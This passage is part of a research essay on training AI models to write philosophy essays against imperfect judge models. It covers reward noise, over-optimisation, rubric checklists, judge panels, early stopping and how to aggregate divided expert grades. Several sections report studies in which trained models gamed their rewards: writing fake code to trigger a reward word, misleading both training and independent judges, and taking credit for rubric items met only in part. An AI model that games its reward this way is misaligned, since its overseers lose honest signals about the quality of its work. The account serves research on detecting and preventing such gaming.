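The judge's correlation with quality on the original test essays would still be 0.66. If each standard deviation of extra confidence lowered an essay's quality by even a tenth of a standard deviation, the later rounds would make the essays worse while their scores kept rising.

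Length can have the same effect. Users often prefer long answers to concise ones, and reward models can pick up this bias, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes a system for long-form writing that gives a separate reward for length within a target range and puts all parts of the reward on a comparable scale so that length and format can't outweigh quality.

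### Random and systematic reward error

A reward error is random if it doesn't depend on the text once we know how good the text is. Suppose a judge passes or fails essays and gets 20% of both good and bad ones wrong at random. Good essays pass 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, so writing a good essay still pays, and nothing the model writes can make a mistake more likely. The advantage of a good essay shrinks by the factor

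1 − false pass rate − false fail rate

which is 0.6 here. In theory the model learns more slowly but in the right direction, as long as this factor is above zero.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of reward errors, most of them in mathematics and programming. In one, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which cuts the factor to 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when every reward was correct. But another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped. Slower learning can also become a permanent loss if training stops after a fixed time. In a study with that design, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending partly on the model.

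A systematic error depends on a property of the text, so the writing model may learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by training small models to add and subtract decimals, a task whose answers a program can always check. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. To test systematic errors, they made the reward accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and mostly still reasoned correctly, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with correct rewards. When the word was "python", the model learned to write fake code with a made-up result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

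The error rate before training was a poor predictor of how much harm the errors would do. In another experiment, the reward accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. When it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low, it made fewer errors at the start but the final result was worse, apparently because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. For trigger phrases, the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already used the phrase and whether the phrase tended to appear in correct answers. A confident tone is common in essays from the start and compatible with good argument. If these results carry over to philosophy, a judge that overrates confidence would be more likely to stop the essays from improving than to make them much worse.

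Wrongly harsh judges did less harm. When the reward rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept learning. A philosophy judge that marked down the first person would probably teach a writing model to avoid "I". That would be annoying, but it wouldn't by itself reward bad arguments.

Disagreement among the experts, whose grades correlate at r = 0.44, may harm the writing model less than a modest shared preference for something that is easy to add to any essay. A judge trained on enough grades averages out much of the experts' independent error. Its remaining mistakes depend on the text, but Gupta and Joshi found that systematic errors act much like noise if a model can't learn to trigger them.

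It is also risky to infer that a judge is good because the model trained on it improved. In one study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from two other families improved little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the explanation. One possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions.

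### Over-optimised judges

*RubricArmor* (2026) recounts the typical pattern, which Gao and colleagues described in 2023. Past a certain point, further training against a reward model lowered the score given by a second, "gold" reward model, which they used in place of human opinion.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated this test with newer judges on a broad mix of requests. A large model served as the gold judge and labelled the data used to train smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring and others scored directly. After training, the two kinds differed only slightly in how well they agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set.

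When the writing model was trained with judges that scored directly, its reward kept rising while the gold judge's scores began to fall. With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose too, and the trained model beat its comparison model about 90% of the time on a test of creative writing. But when the team read the texts, they found that the model had learned to mislead judges instead of answering better. It misled both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, which judged the creative writing test and had played no part in the training. A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence of quality unless someone reads the texts.

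A model can still learn to exploit an imperfect judge when the judge grades with a checklist. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with one judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured the share of newly credited criteria for which three stronger judges all rejected the credit. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

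The judge mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. A philosophy essay could similarly get credit for "states and answers the strongest objection" by stating the objection without answering it.

Using a stronger judge didn't make up for gaps in the checklist. Judges that used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. These judges were also language models, so the comparison doesn't establish what doctors or scientists would have preferred.

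Adding up the items on a checklist can also distort the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. If a philosophy checklist has ten equally weighted items, an essay that fails only the item requiring a valid central argument scores 0.9, while an essay with a valid argument that lacks a definition and a signpost scores 0.8. A developer can reduce this problem by giving credit for a group of criteria only when the essay meets all of them.

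### The co-scientist study

Very few studies have had human experts assess a model trained this way. Goel and colleagues' work on research plans is the most useful comparison for philosophy, because experts can't look up whether a plan is good.

The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,872 goals drawn from machine learning papers, and the model wrote eight plans for each goal. The team gave the grader, the frozen copy of the original model, the ten-item checklist, a reference solution and seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. An item counted only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of the guidelines. The grader was too lenient at first, so the team told it to list weaknesses before grading the items. Plans also grew much longer in early experiments, so the team penalised any plan over 750 words.

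For the human test, three experts compared the original and trained models' plans for each of 100 new goals, with 45 minutes allotted to each comparison. The trained model had a 70% win rate and an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the original. The experts favoured its plans on meeting the requirements (77.1%) and soundness (72.5%), but not on clarity (43.7%) or feasibility (36.4%).

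Where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2. We would expect a similar split, about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses, if each expert had independently preferred the trained model's plan with a 70% chance on every goal. The result therefore adds little to the 70% figure and is not evidence that experts agreed about which goals the training had helped with. Ties between plans make this comparison rough.

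The team also tested three leading models of the time as judges, comparing their preferences with those of the expert majority.

| Judge | Agreement with expert majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

The percentages overstate how well the judges did. A rule that always picked the trained model's plan would probably have matched the majority on about three quarters of the goals, as often as the best judge, yet its kappa would be zero. The consensus kappa has a margin of error of about 0.20 either way, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

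None of these three judges supplied the reward, but Claude 4 Sonnet's scores helped the team decide when to stop training. From about step 120 (a step is one round of adjustments to the model), the training grader's scores kept rising, while Claude's began to diverge from them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the training grader to score them too highly. The team therefore used the model from step 100.

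This was sensible, but Claude's preferences matched the experts' no better than chance. The experts saw only the final choice, so we don't know whether they would have preferred a model from step 60 or step 200. Their low marks for feasibility suggest that one kind of over-optimisation had already begun. During training, the grader's scores for the plans' cost and effort efficiency had risen while Claude's had fallen.

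The study is good evidence that training against an imperfect judge can produce work that experts prefer. It doesn't show how long the improvement would have continued with more training. Also, a plan that meets a list of requirements is easier to grade than a philosophical argument.

### Using several judges

If judges make different mistakes, a text that fools one may not fool the others. Averaging k judges whose errors have a correlation of c with one another is worth

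k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried about two independent votes' worth of information. By this formula, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.3.

A weak judge can also lower a panel's agreement with experts. In Goel and colleagues' study, the majority vote of three judges matched the experts less well than GPT-5 did alone, although the difference is within the margin of error.

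Splitting the grading among judges may help more than having them all do the same grading. In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) had separate copies of a model grade different aspects of an essay, such as organisation and grammar, and another copy combine the results. On 48 essays from practice tests for graduate admissions, this raised one model's weighted kappa with the official scores from 0.680 to 0.813. But they didn't train a writing model against the combined score. Gupta and Joshi reviewed two methods for combining correlated judges and report that nobody has tested either as a reward.

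Developers can also reserve some judges for evaluation, as in *Writing-RL* (2025). This exposes errors specific to the training judge, but Liu and colleagues' results show that it can miss errors that judges share.

### Penalising disagreement between judges

Another option is to lower the reward when judges disagree. If three judges give one draft 8, 8 and 8 and another 10, 10 and 5, the second has the higher average, 8.3. Subtracting half the standard deviation of the scores cuts it to about 7.2, so the first draft gets the higher reward. This reduces the reward for fooling only some of the judges, but it doesn't correct errors they all make.

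Penalizing disagreement among judges is riskier in philosophy, where good judges may disagree because an argument is original or controversial. If four judge models gave a critique the same scores that Cooper and colleagues' graders gave the one about freedom and disability, subtracting a full standard deviation from the average would lower the reward from 0.63 to 0.47. A duller critique that every judge scored at 0.50 would get a higher reward. A writing model trained with a large penalty would learn to avoid the arguments that philosophers find most worth discussing. Using a small penalty, or only sending disputed texts to a human reader, seems safer.

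### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls during training, a developer can keep a version of the model saved near the peak. The training judge's score does not help find that peak. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the score was highest at or close to the end of training. With the weak medical judge, performance on a separate health test peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain.

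*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simple way to watch for this. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same new answers, and the developer tracks the gap between their scores. The paper's countermeasure is to leave out some criteria at random during training, which makes it harder for the model to tailor its answers to a fixed list.

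Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They have the trained model write answers while it can see the checklist, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the checklist without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' scores peaked. But with the strong training judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of the run, even though judges without the checklist preferred the original model. The method can detect when a model has stopped improving on the checklist, but not whether the checklist is incomplete.

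Developers can also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits how much it can exploit the judge but may also hold back real improvement. In a smaller version of Goel and colleagues' experiment, removing this penalty raised the share of checklist items that Claude marked as satisfied from 23.3% to 29.7%. Liu and colleagues also saw no benefit from the penalty.

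### Fresh expert panels

A judge's accuracy can change as the writing model changes. *POLARIS* (2026), on training models to write long stories, warns that a trained reward model can become less accurate as new texts grow less like the ones it learned from. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's errors on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. For philosophy, experts would need to grade new essays, because their grades of the old ones can't reveal a habit the model acquired later.

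Experts can't grade often enough to correct a faulty reward during training. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty reward with a correct one at intervals. Doing so every 10 steps fixed most of the damage when progress had only stalled, but preventing a collapse took a correct reward every 2 steps. Even then, the model usually kept its trigger phrase and learned to combine it with correct answers. Their runs had 500 steps with 256 answers each, so a correct reward every 10 steps meant 12,800 verdicts. At ten minutes per text, experts would need more than 2,100 hours.

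Checking a few versions of the model is more realistic. Goel and colleagues' 300 comparisons took 225 hours and measured the experts' preference to within about 5 percentage points. Dividing that effort between an early, a middle and a late version would make each estimate less precise but could show whether experts' opinion of the model had started to fall.

Such a panel should mainly compare versions of the model, because ranking individual essays gets harder as they become more alike. If r was 0.44 on the original essays and the new ones vary half as much in quality, r falls to about 0.16. The average of five experts' grades would then have a reliability of 0.50 instead of 0.80.

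The new grades can also help retrain the judge, but how well this works depends on which essays the experts read. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model learned mathematics by treating its own most common answers as correct. It collapsed when researchers supplied correct labels for a random 20% of problems, but not when they chose the problems carefully. A developer could send experts the essays whose scores had risen most, along with a random sample to estimate the judge's overall bias.

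Retraining is unlikely to fix the judge permanently. Gupta and Joshi describe training a judge to resist short strings of text that had fooled it. This prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred without it, but a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted eight known biases in a judge to see when a model would start to exploit them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model never exploited two of the biases and began exploiting the other six after 68 to 478 steps. A single check early in training could therefore miss exploitation that starts later.

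Experts who overrate a confident tone will approve the same essays as a judge with the same bias. To test whether experts have this bias, a developer could tone down the assertive phrases in some of the new essays without changing the arguments, then give the original and revised versions to different experts.

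## Questions on which experts hold opposed views

Suppose ten philosophers grade two essays on whether it is wrong to eat meat. All ten give the first essay 6 out of 10. Five give the second essay 9 and the other five give it 3, so it also averages 6, even though no grader thinks it deserves a 6.

In the error model, a grade is the consensus score plus an error, so every grade of the second essay contains an error of 3 marks. This description fits poorly if the graders split according to their views on meat, because each of them would probably give the same grade on a second reading, and anyone who knew their views could have predicted it. Adding graders only makes the estimate of the average more precise. If the profession is evenly divided, the average of 100 graders will typically fall within 0.3 of 6, even though no grader would give the essay a 6.

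### Noisy graders and divided schools

Single-grader reliability, r, doesn't show whether a profession has careless graders or opposed schools. Suppose that in each of two professions, grades have a variance of 9, with 4 from consensus scores and 5 from errors, so r is 0.44. In the first, all the errors are independent. In the second, 2 of the 5 units of error variance come from a division into two equal schools that shift grades in opposite directions, and the other 3 come from individual differences.

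The scores of two randomly chosen graders have an expected correlation of 0.44 in both professions. But in the divided profession, the correlation is 0.67 for graders from the same school and 0.22 for graders from opposed schools. A judge model that had learned one school's standards perfectly would correlate at 0.82 with that school's graders and at 0.27 with the others. A judge model that returned the exact consensus score would correlate at 0.67 with every grader.

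A developer can see the difference only by recording information about the graders, such as their views or training. Diederich and colleagues had to infer their groups of readers from the grades alone, which is much harder.

### How divided philosophers are

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey is the best evidence on philosophers' views. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The last column gives the chance that two respondents picked at random disagree, counting only those who chose one of the two answers.

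| Question | Yes | No | Chance that two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | 38% | 42% | 50% |
| Would a person survive a teletransporter that rebuilt them from new matter? | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| Is the mind physical? | 52% | 32% | 47% |
| Is moral realism true? | 62% | 26% | 42% |
| Does God exist? | 19% | 67% | 34% |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | 82% | 13% | 24% |

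In ethics, 37% of respondents favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, with some choosing more than one. The organisers surveyed only philosophers who publish in English or work in English-speaking countries, and drew their questions from the analytic tradition. A survey of more traditions might well find deeper divisions.

The answers about method may matter more for grading. A philosopher can admire an essay despite disagreeing with its view of God, for example, but this is harder when the essay's whole method seems worthless. Half the respondents counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, while 29% rejected it. For experimental philosophy, which often uses surveys and psychological experiments, 33% accepted it and 36% rejected it. The respondents didn't grade anything, so the survey can't show how often these disagreements lead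 to different grades.

### Whether opponents can agree about an argument

Pryor's *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper* makes the optimistic claim that graders can agree about an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. Pryor grades papers on understanding, quality of argument, and clear, well-organised writing. *Writing A Philosophy Paper* similarly tells students that a teacher's opinion of the conclusion is irrelevant to the grade.

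Both are statements of how teachers ought to grade. According to Pfister, the philosopher James Campbell listed agreement with the grader's own position among the criteria that teachers use in practice, consciously or not, and urged them to use it as little as possible.

Pryor's claim is believable for much of what he looks for in an essay. Graders with opposed views can usually agree on whether the thesis is clear, whether the examples help and whether the essay describes a rival view accurately. They will find it harder to agree on the quality of the arguments, even if they are unbiased.

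Suppose an essay validly derives its conclusion from two premises, so if both premises are true, the conclusion is too. A grader who gives the conclusion a 10% chance must give at most a 10% chance to the premises both being true, and so at most a 55% chance to at least one of them. A grader who is 90% sure of the conclusion can consistently give each premise a 95% chance. If a good argument needs plausible premises, these two graders should disagree about how good this one is.

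Pryor's advice to students reduces the problem by telling them to make a small point and start from assumptions their opponents share. But opponents may share few assumptions on big questions. Smith (2024) notes in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* that philosophers disagree even about whether intuitions count as evidence.

Graders could instead ask whether other reasonable people might accept the premises. Chappell's questions for referees in Daily Nous include how likely a reasonable, well-informed but undecided reader is to change their credences after reading the paper. He also thinks that referees give too much weight to their own, often idiosyncratic, judgments about whether an argument succeeds. Graders with opposed views might agree more about how an undecided reader would respond than about whether the argument succeeds, but this is a guess.

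### Whether graders favour conclusions they share

There is good evidence that people judge arguments for their own side more leniently, although little of it comes from philosophy and none of the studies below had philosophers grade essays.

In a 1979 experiment that Smith describes, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed people two fictitious studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Supporters of the death penalty found the first study more convincing, and opponents the second. The participants' task resembled grading, but they were not expert graders. Smith adds that researchers, mostly studying university students, have found no link between intelligence and this kind of bias.

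Michael Mahoney studied a task closer to expert grading in *Publication Prejudices* (1977). He sent 75 journal reviewers psychology manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. Reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their theoretical perspective. Since the procedures were the same, differences in method are unlikely to explain this bias. But a reviewer could still reasonably find a surprising result less credible, as with the two premises above.

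In *Ideological Diversity, Hostility, and Discrimination in Philosophy*, Peters and colleagues (2020) surveyed philosophers about political bias. About 75% of the 794 respondents leaned left, and a significant minority said they would be willing to discriminate against colleagues with the opposite ideology. This stated willingness doesn't establish how much their marks would change.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read moral cases affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. The order even changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, neither expertise on the issue nor time to reflect reduced such effects. These experiments didn't involve grading or a preference for shared conclusions. But if a grader's acceptance of a premise depends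 on which example came first, some apparent disagreement between schools may be occasion error.

A fairly simple direct test would have physicalists, who think the mind is physical, and dualists, who think it isn't, grade philosophy essays on both sides. Suppose physicalists give the physicalist essays an average of 7 and the dualist essays 5, while dualists give both groups of essays 6. The gap in favour of the physicalist essays is then 2 marks among physicalists and 0 among dualists. If the two groups of graders are equally biased, the physicalist essays are 1 mark better by a neutral standard, and each group's bias shifts the gap by 1 mark towards its own side. This calculation uses only the gap between each group's own grades, so it still works if one group grades more harshly overall.

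### Jury theorems for reviewers

Biases like these may cancel out in a large panel. *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2025) makes a similar case for replacing journals' one to three referees with open review by many readers.

The argument begins with Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If reviewers vote independently on whether a paper is good, and are right more than half the time on average, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority verdict. When each reviewer is right 51% of the time, the majority of 100 reviewers is wrong about 38% of the time. With 100,000 reviewers, it is wrong about once in 10 billion.

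Arvan and colleagues then prove a version for scores. They assume that every reviewer has the same expected score, q, for a given paper, and that better papers have a higher q. Individual scores vary independently around q with variance σ². The average of n reviewers' scores then has variance σ²/n, so a larger panel is less likely to rank two papers in the wrong order.

Their last version adds reviewers' reasons. It represents a paper by its position on many features, such as how widely it generalises its results, and each reviewer has a somewhat distorted picture of which combinations of features are best. If the distortions are independent and average to zero, the panel's combined picture tends to approach the shared standard as the panel grows. They measure closeness by comparing the centre of the combined picture with the centre of the standard, which they admit is crude.

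All three results require that reviewers are competent, that they share a standard of quality, and that their errors are independent. Arvan and colleagues argue that anyone who trusts peer review must already accept that reviewers are competent and share a standard, because otherwise a referee's approval would give nobody else a reason to read the paper. This is a fair argument against defenders of journals, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

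On contested questions, the assumption that graders share a standard is the one that most obviously fails. The essay on meat has an expected score of 9 from one camp and 3 from the other, so there is no single q. Carole Lee defended disagreement among referees with different expertise, but these graders differ from such referees because they may be judging the same step of the argument.

The formula for scores still works if each reviewer is drawn at random from the whole profession. The expected score is then 6, with a variance of 9, and the average of a large panel approaches 6. But that average depends on who is in the profession. If the camp that likes the essay grew to 70%, the expected score would rise to 7.2 even though the essay hadn't changed, and it would rank above an essay that everyone grades 6.5.

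Arvan and colleagues recommend publishing the median as well as the average. For the essay on meat, the median of five grades is always 9 or 3, depending on which camp holds the majority. If three graders give 9 and two give 3, the average is 6.6 and the median is 9. A gap that large is at least a reason to look at the individual grades.

Competence can also fail when reviewers are more lenient towards conclusions they like, and a large panel can then pass most bad arguments for popular views. Suppose that reviewers recognise a bad paper 80% of the time if they dislike its conclusion but only 20% of the time if they like it, and that 60% of the profession likes the conclusion. The average reviewer is then right 44% of the time. The majority of 101 reviewers would be right only about 11% of the time, and adding reviewers would lower that figure further. For an equally bad paper with the opposite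 conclusion, which the other 40% like, the same panel would be right about 89% of the time.

Real reviewers are surely less partisan than that. But Arvan and colleagues themselves cite evidence that agreement between referees barely exceeds chance, which they think suggests that individual referees may be right only slightly more than half the time. If so, a small bias in favour of the majority's view could push their accuracy below half, and the theorem would then imply that adding referees makes their collective verdict less likely to be right.

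How graders are recruited partly determines whether their errors are independent. Smith repeats G. A. Cohen's observation that most of Cohen's generation at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those educated at Harvard mostly didn't. A panel from one department could share an error on any essay that relied on the distinction. Arvan and colleagues hope that a diverse crowd will avoid this, which is reasonable for biases that vary between people or departments, but less so for biases that most of the profession shares.

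### Whether agreement is a sign of truth

Smith asks whether agreement among philosophers is a reason to believe what they agree on. Condorcet's theorem implies that it would be if philosophers were independent and competent. She thinks they may be independent enough. They influence one another, but they rarely adopt a view just because a leading figure holds it, and journals reward originality.

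She finds no good reason to think they are right more than half the time on average, as the theorem requires. People who start with a strong opinion tend to find reasons to keep it, so the group's accuracy depends on how many members happened to start with the right opinion. Nobody can check that without already knowing the answer. She allows for possible exceptions, such as the existence of an external world, where most people probably start with the right belief. Narrow, abstract questions should also be safer than questions about God or politics, though philosophers can become strongly attached to theories as students.

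One objection to Smith's argument is that philosophers change their minds. Frank Jackson, for example, gave up his own argument against physicalism. Smith replies that bias is only a tendency. Another objection is that her argument would also discredit agreement among scientists, who are no less biased. She replies that scientists can often settle a dispute with new data, as chemists did when experiments on combustion refuted the theory of phlogiston.

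Smith's argument is a good reason not to use majority opinion as an answer key for philosophy. But her conclusion that philosophers' agreement isn't even a prima facie reason for belief seems too strong. Bias can't easily explain agreement between people who were inclined to disagree, and such agreement is especially useful in grading.

Two graders' reports of a fallacy can be much stronger evidence when the graders come from opposed schools than when both dislike the essay's conclusion. Suppose graders are checking an essay that defends physicalism. Dualists look hard for a fallacy, and report one 80% of the time when it exists and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Physicalists report one 50% of the time when it exists and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If two dualists independently report a fallacy, the odds that it exists go up by a factor of (0.80/0.40)², or 4. If a dualist and a physicalist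 independently report it, the factor is (0.80/0.40) × (0.50/0.05), or 20.

### Disagreement between peers

Epistemologists call two people peers on a question when they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging it, and have asked what peers should believe when they disagree. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has a better record at arithmetic, so both should become much less confident in their answers.

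Christensen, Adam Elga and other conciliationists think that when a peer disagrees with us, we should generally move towards the peer's view. Arvan and colleagues cite Christensen and Elga in support of averaging reviewers' scores. On this view, if the graders who gave the essay on meat a 9 and a 3 were peers, they should move towards 6, and the average would describe what they ought to think after learning of the disagreement.

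Others defend a steadfast view. In his early work, Thomas Kelly argued that a person who assessed the evidence correctly doesn't have to revise their conclusion just because a peer assessed the same evidence badly. A grader who has seen why an objection succeeds still has reason to accept it when a colleague fails to see why. The view is plausible but of little use to a developer, who doesn't know which grader was right.

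Conciliationism gives a developer more guidance, but it supports averaging least where grades are most divided. Elga noted that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate usually disagree about many connected questions, so each has little reason to regard the other as equally reliable about abortion. Graders who differ by 6 marks over an essay on meat may be in the same position. A disagreement about whether an essay misquotes Kant is more like one between friends who calculate different shares of a restaurant bill, and it makes sense to average the grades or check the text.

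### Four ways to set the reward

A developer still has to turn divided grades into a reward. In the table, two schools of equal size, A and B, grade three invented essays. The last column assumes that both schools would give the same mark if asked to grade only accuracy, valid reasoning and clarity.

| Essay | School A | School B | Average | Standard deviation | Shared qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
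| Bold | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Cautious | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixed | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 7 |

The mixed essay has the highest average score. School B rates the cautious essay highest, while school A rates the bold essay highest. The bold essay also scores highest on shared qualities. None of these results comes from measurement error, so the developer has to decide what the reward should measure.

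### Averaging the experts

A reward based on the average grade is reliable if another large panel with the same mix of schools would give nearly the same score. The methods for calculating r, panel size and the agreement ceiling all apply. This design is also the easiest to train, because a judge can learn an average from one grade per essay.

Averaging experts' grades hides their disagreement, and training on the average can turn a modest majority among them into near-unanimity in a model's essays. Among PhilPapers respondents who chose a side, 62% were physicalists. If graders gave 9 to essays on their own side and 3 to the others, a physicalist essay would average 6.7 and an equally good dualist essay 5.3. A writing model that could choose its own conclusion would learn to defend physicalism nearly every time. A much smaller preference among graders for their own side would push the model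 in the same direction, but more slowly.

A developer can reduce this effect by comparing only drafts that defend the same conclusion. A school's preference for that conclusion then raises every draft's score by about the same amount, so it cancels out in the comparison, as a grader's severity does. Graders still disagree about premises and methods.

### Predicting the spread of grades

A judge could predict how many experts would give each mark. It is reliable if its predictions match the grades of a new panel. For example, if it predicts an even split between high and low marks on each of 100 essays, about half of the new grades should be high, and the experts should disagree about individual essays.

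That last condition requires several graders per essay. If each essay has only one grade, two essays that the judge can't distinguish may get a 9 and a 3, and those grades don't show whether the graders disagree or one essay is much better. A standard deviation isn't enough either, because a wide bell curve centred on 6 can have the same standard deviation as grades from two opposed camps.

Researchers already test whether models can predict disagreement among people who label data. In the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, organised by Leonardelli and colleagues, some systems predicted the distribution of people's labels and others predicted each person's label. The tasks included labelling irony and sarcasm, which is much simpler than grading philosophy essays. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (Ni and colleagues, 2025) found that models predicted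 disagreement poorly when they had no repeated human labels to learn from. Models trained to reason towards verifiable answers did worse, even though such training usually improves performance.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' judge did little better than chance on pairs that divided the crowd almost evenly. Newer models may do better, and even a rough forecast of the split would be useful. A judge that could identify those pairs as near-ties would be more informative than one that forced a choice.

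However, training still needs a single number, and a distribution can be reduced to one in different ways. If the reward is the share of graders who give at least 7, the bold and mixed essays each get 50% and the cautious one gets zero. If it is the average minus the standard deviation, the cautious essay ranks first. A predicted distribution represents disagreement better than an average does, but the developer still has to decide how much to reward an essay that divides graders.

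### Scoring by a school's standard

The reward could also measure how good an essay is by the standards of a particular school of philosophy. Teachers sometimes openly judge essays this way. George Washington University's *A Guide to Writing Philosophy Papers* says that its guidelines reflect training in the analytic tradition, and tells students to check that their own class and instructor belong to that tradition.

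In Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy*, Joel Katzav and Krist Vaesen similarly propose that journals assess each paper by standards that match its approach. They argue that leading journals treat the mainstream's ideas of rigour and clarity as if all philosophers shared them, although nobody has shown that the mainstream approach reliably answers philosophical questions.

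Here "reliable" means that the judge agrees with a panel from the chosen school. This is easier to achieve than agreement with a panel from the whole profession, because members of a school agree more with one another. In the earlier example of a divided profession, the average of two graders from the same school measures that school's consensus with a reliability of 0.80. Measuring the whole profession's consensus with the same reliability takes five graders drawn from the whole profession.

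Scores from different schools aren't comparable, so an 8 from one and a 6 from another don't show which essay is better. Any mistake that a school's members share also becomes part of its grading standard.

Someone must also decide which schools count. Katzav and Vaesen want journals to treat all proposed standards as epistemically equal, and one reader asked whether that would include a standard requiring papers to mention the actor John Stamos. A developer can easily reject that standard, but many real cases are harder. About 15% of PhilPapers respondents gave a combined answer on normative ethics, so even sorting the graders into schools would require some arbitrary choices.

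### Rewarding only shared qualities

The developer could instead reward only qualities that opposed schools agree on, such as stating a rival view accurately, reasoning validly and defining terms. Reliability then requires more, because graders from different schools should agree about these qualities as closely as graders from the same school do. The developer can test this by comparing the correlation between graders' scores across schools with the correlation within schools, and should drop or rewrite any criterion for which the two clearly differ.

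Of the four designs, this one makes the best use of agreement between people with opposed views and is the least likely to teach a writing model which conclusions are popular. It is also close to what Pryor promises students.

A reward based only on clarity, accuracy and validity leaves out much of what makes philosophy good. An essay can have all three but start from premises that no one has reason to accept. Opposed schools may also disagree about which premises are interesting, whether an argument is original and whether the question matters. If the reward omits these qualities, a writing model could learn to produce tidy essays that people don't want to read.

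The list of shared qualities may also be shorter than it looks, and even answering objections may not belong on it. A philosopher commenting on the Daily Nous post reported trying and failing to make it a requirement for a senior assignment. Another commenter quoted Bernard Williams, who wanted authors to consider objections but remove all except the most important from the text, as builders remove scaffolding.

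A combination of these designs would lose less than any one of them alone. A developer could require every essay to meet a minimum standard on the shared qualities, then have graders sympathetic to the essay's approach judge its premises and the depth of its argument. An opponent of that approach could look for flaws the sympathetic graders missed. If a sympathetic grader accepted an objection, the essay should lose marks. If the graders still disagreed, the developer could keep both verdicts and give the essay less weight in training.
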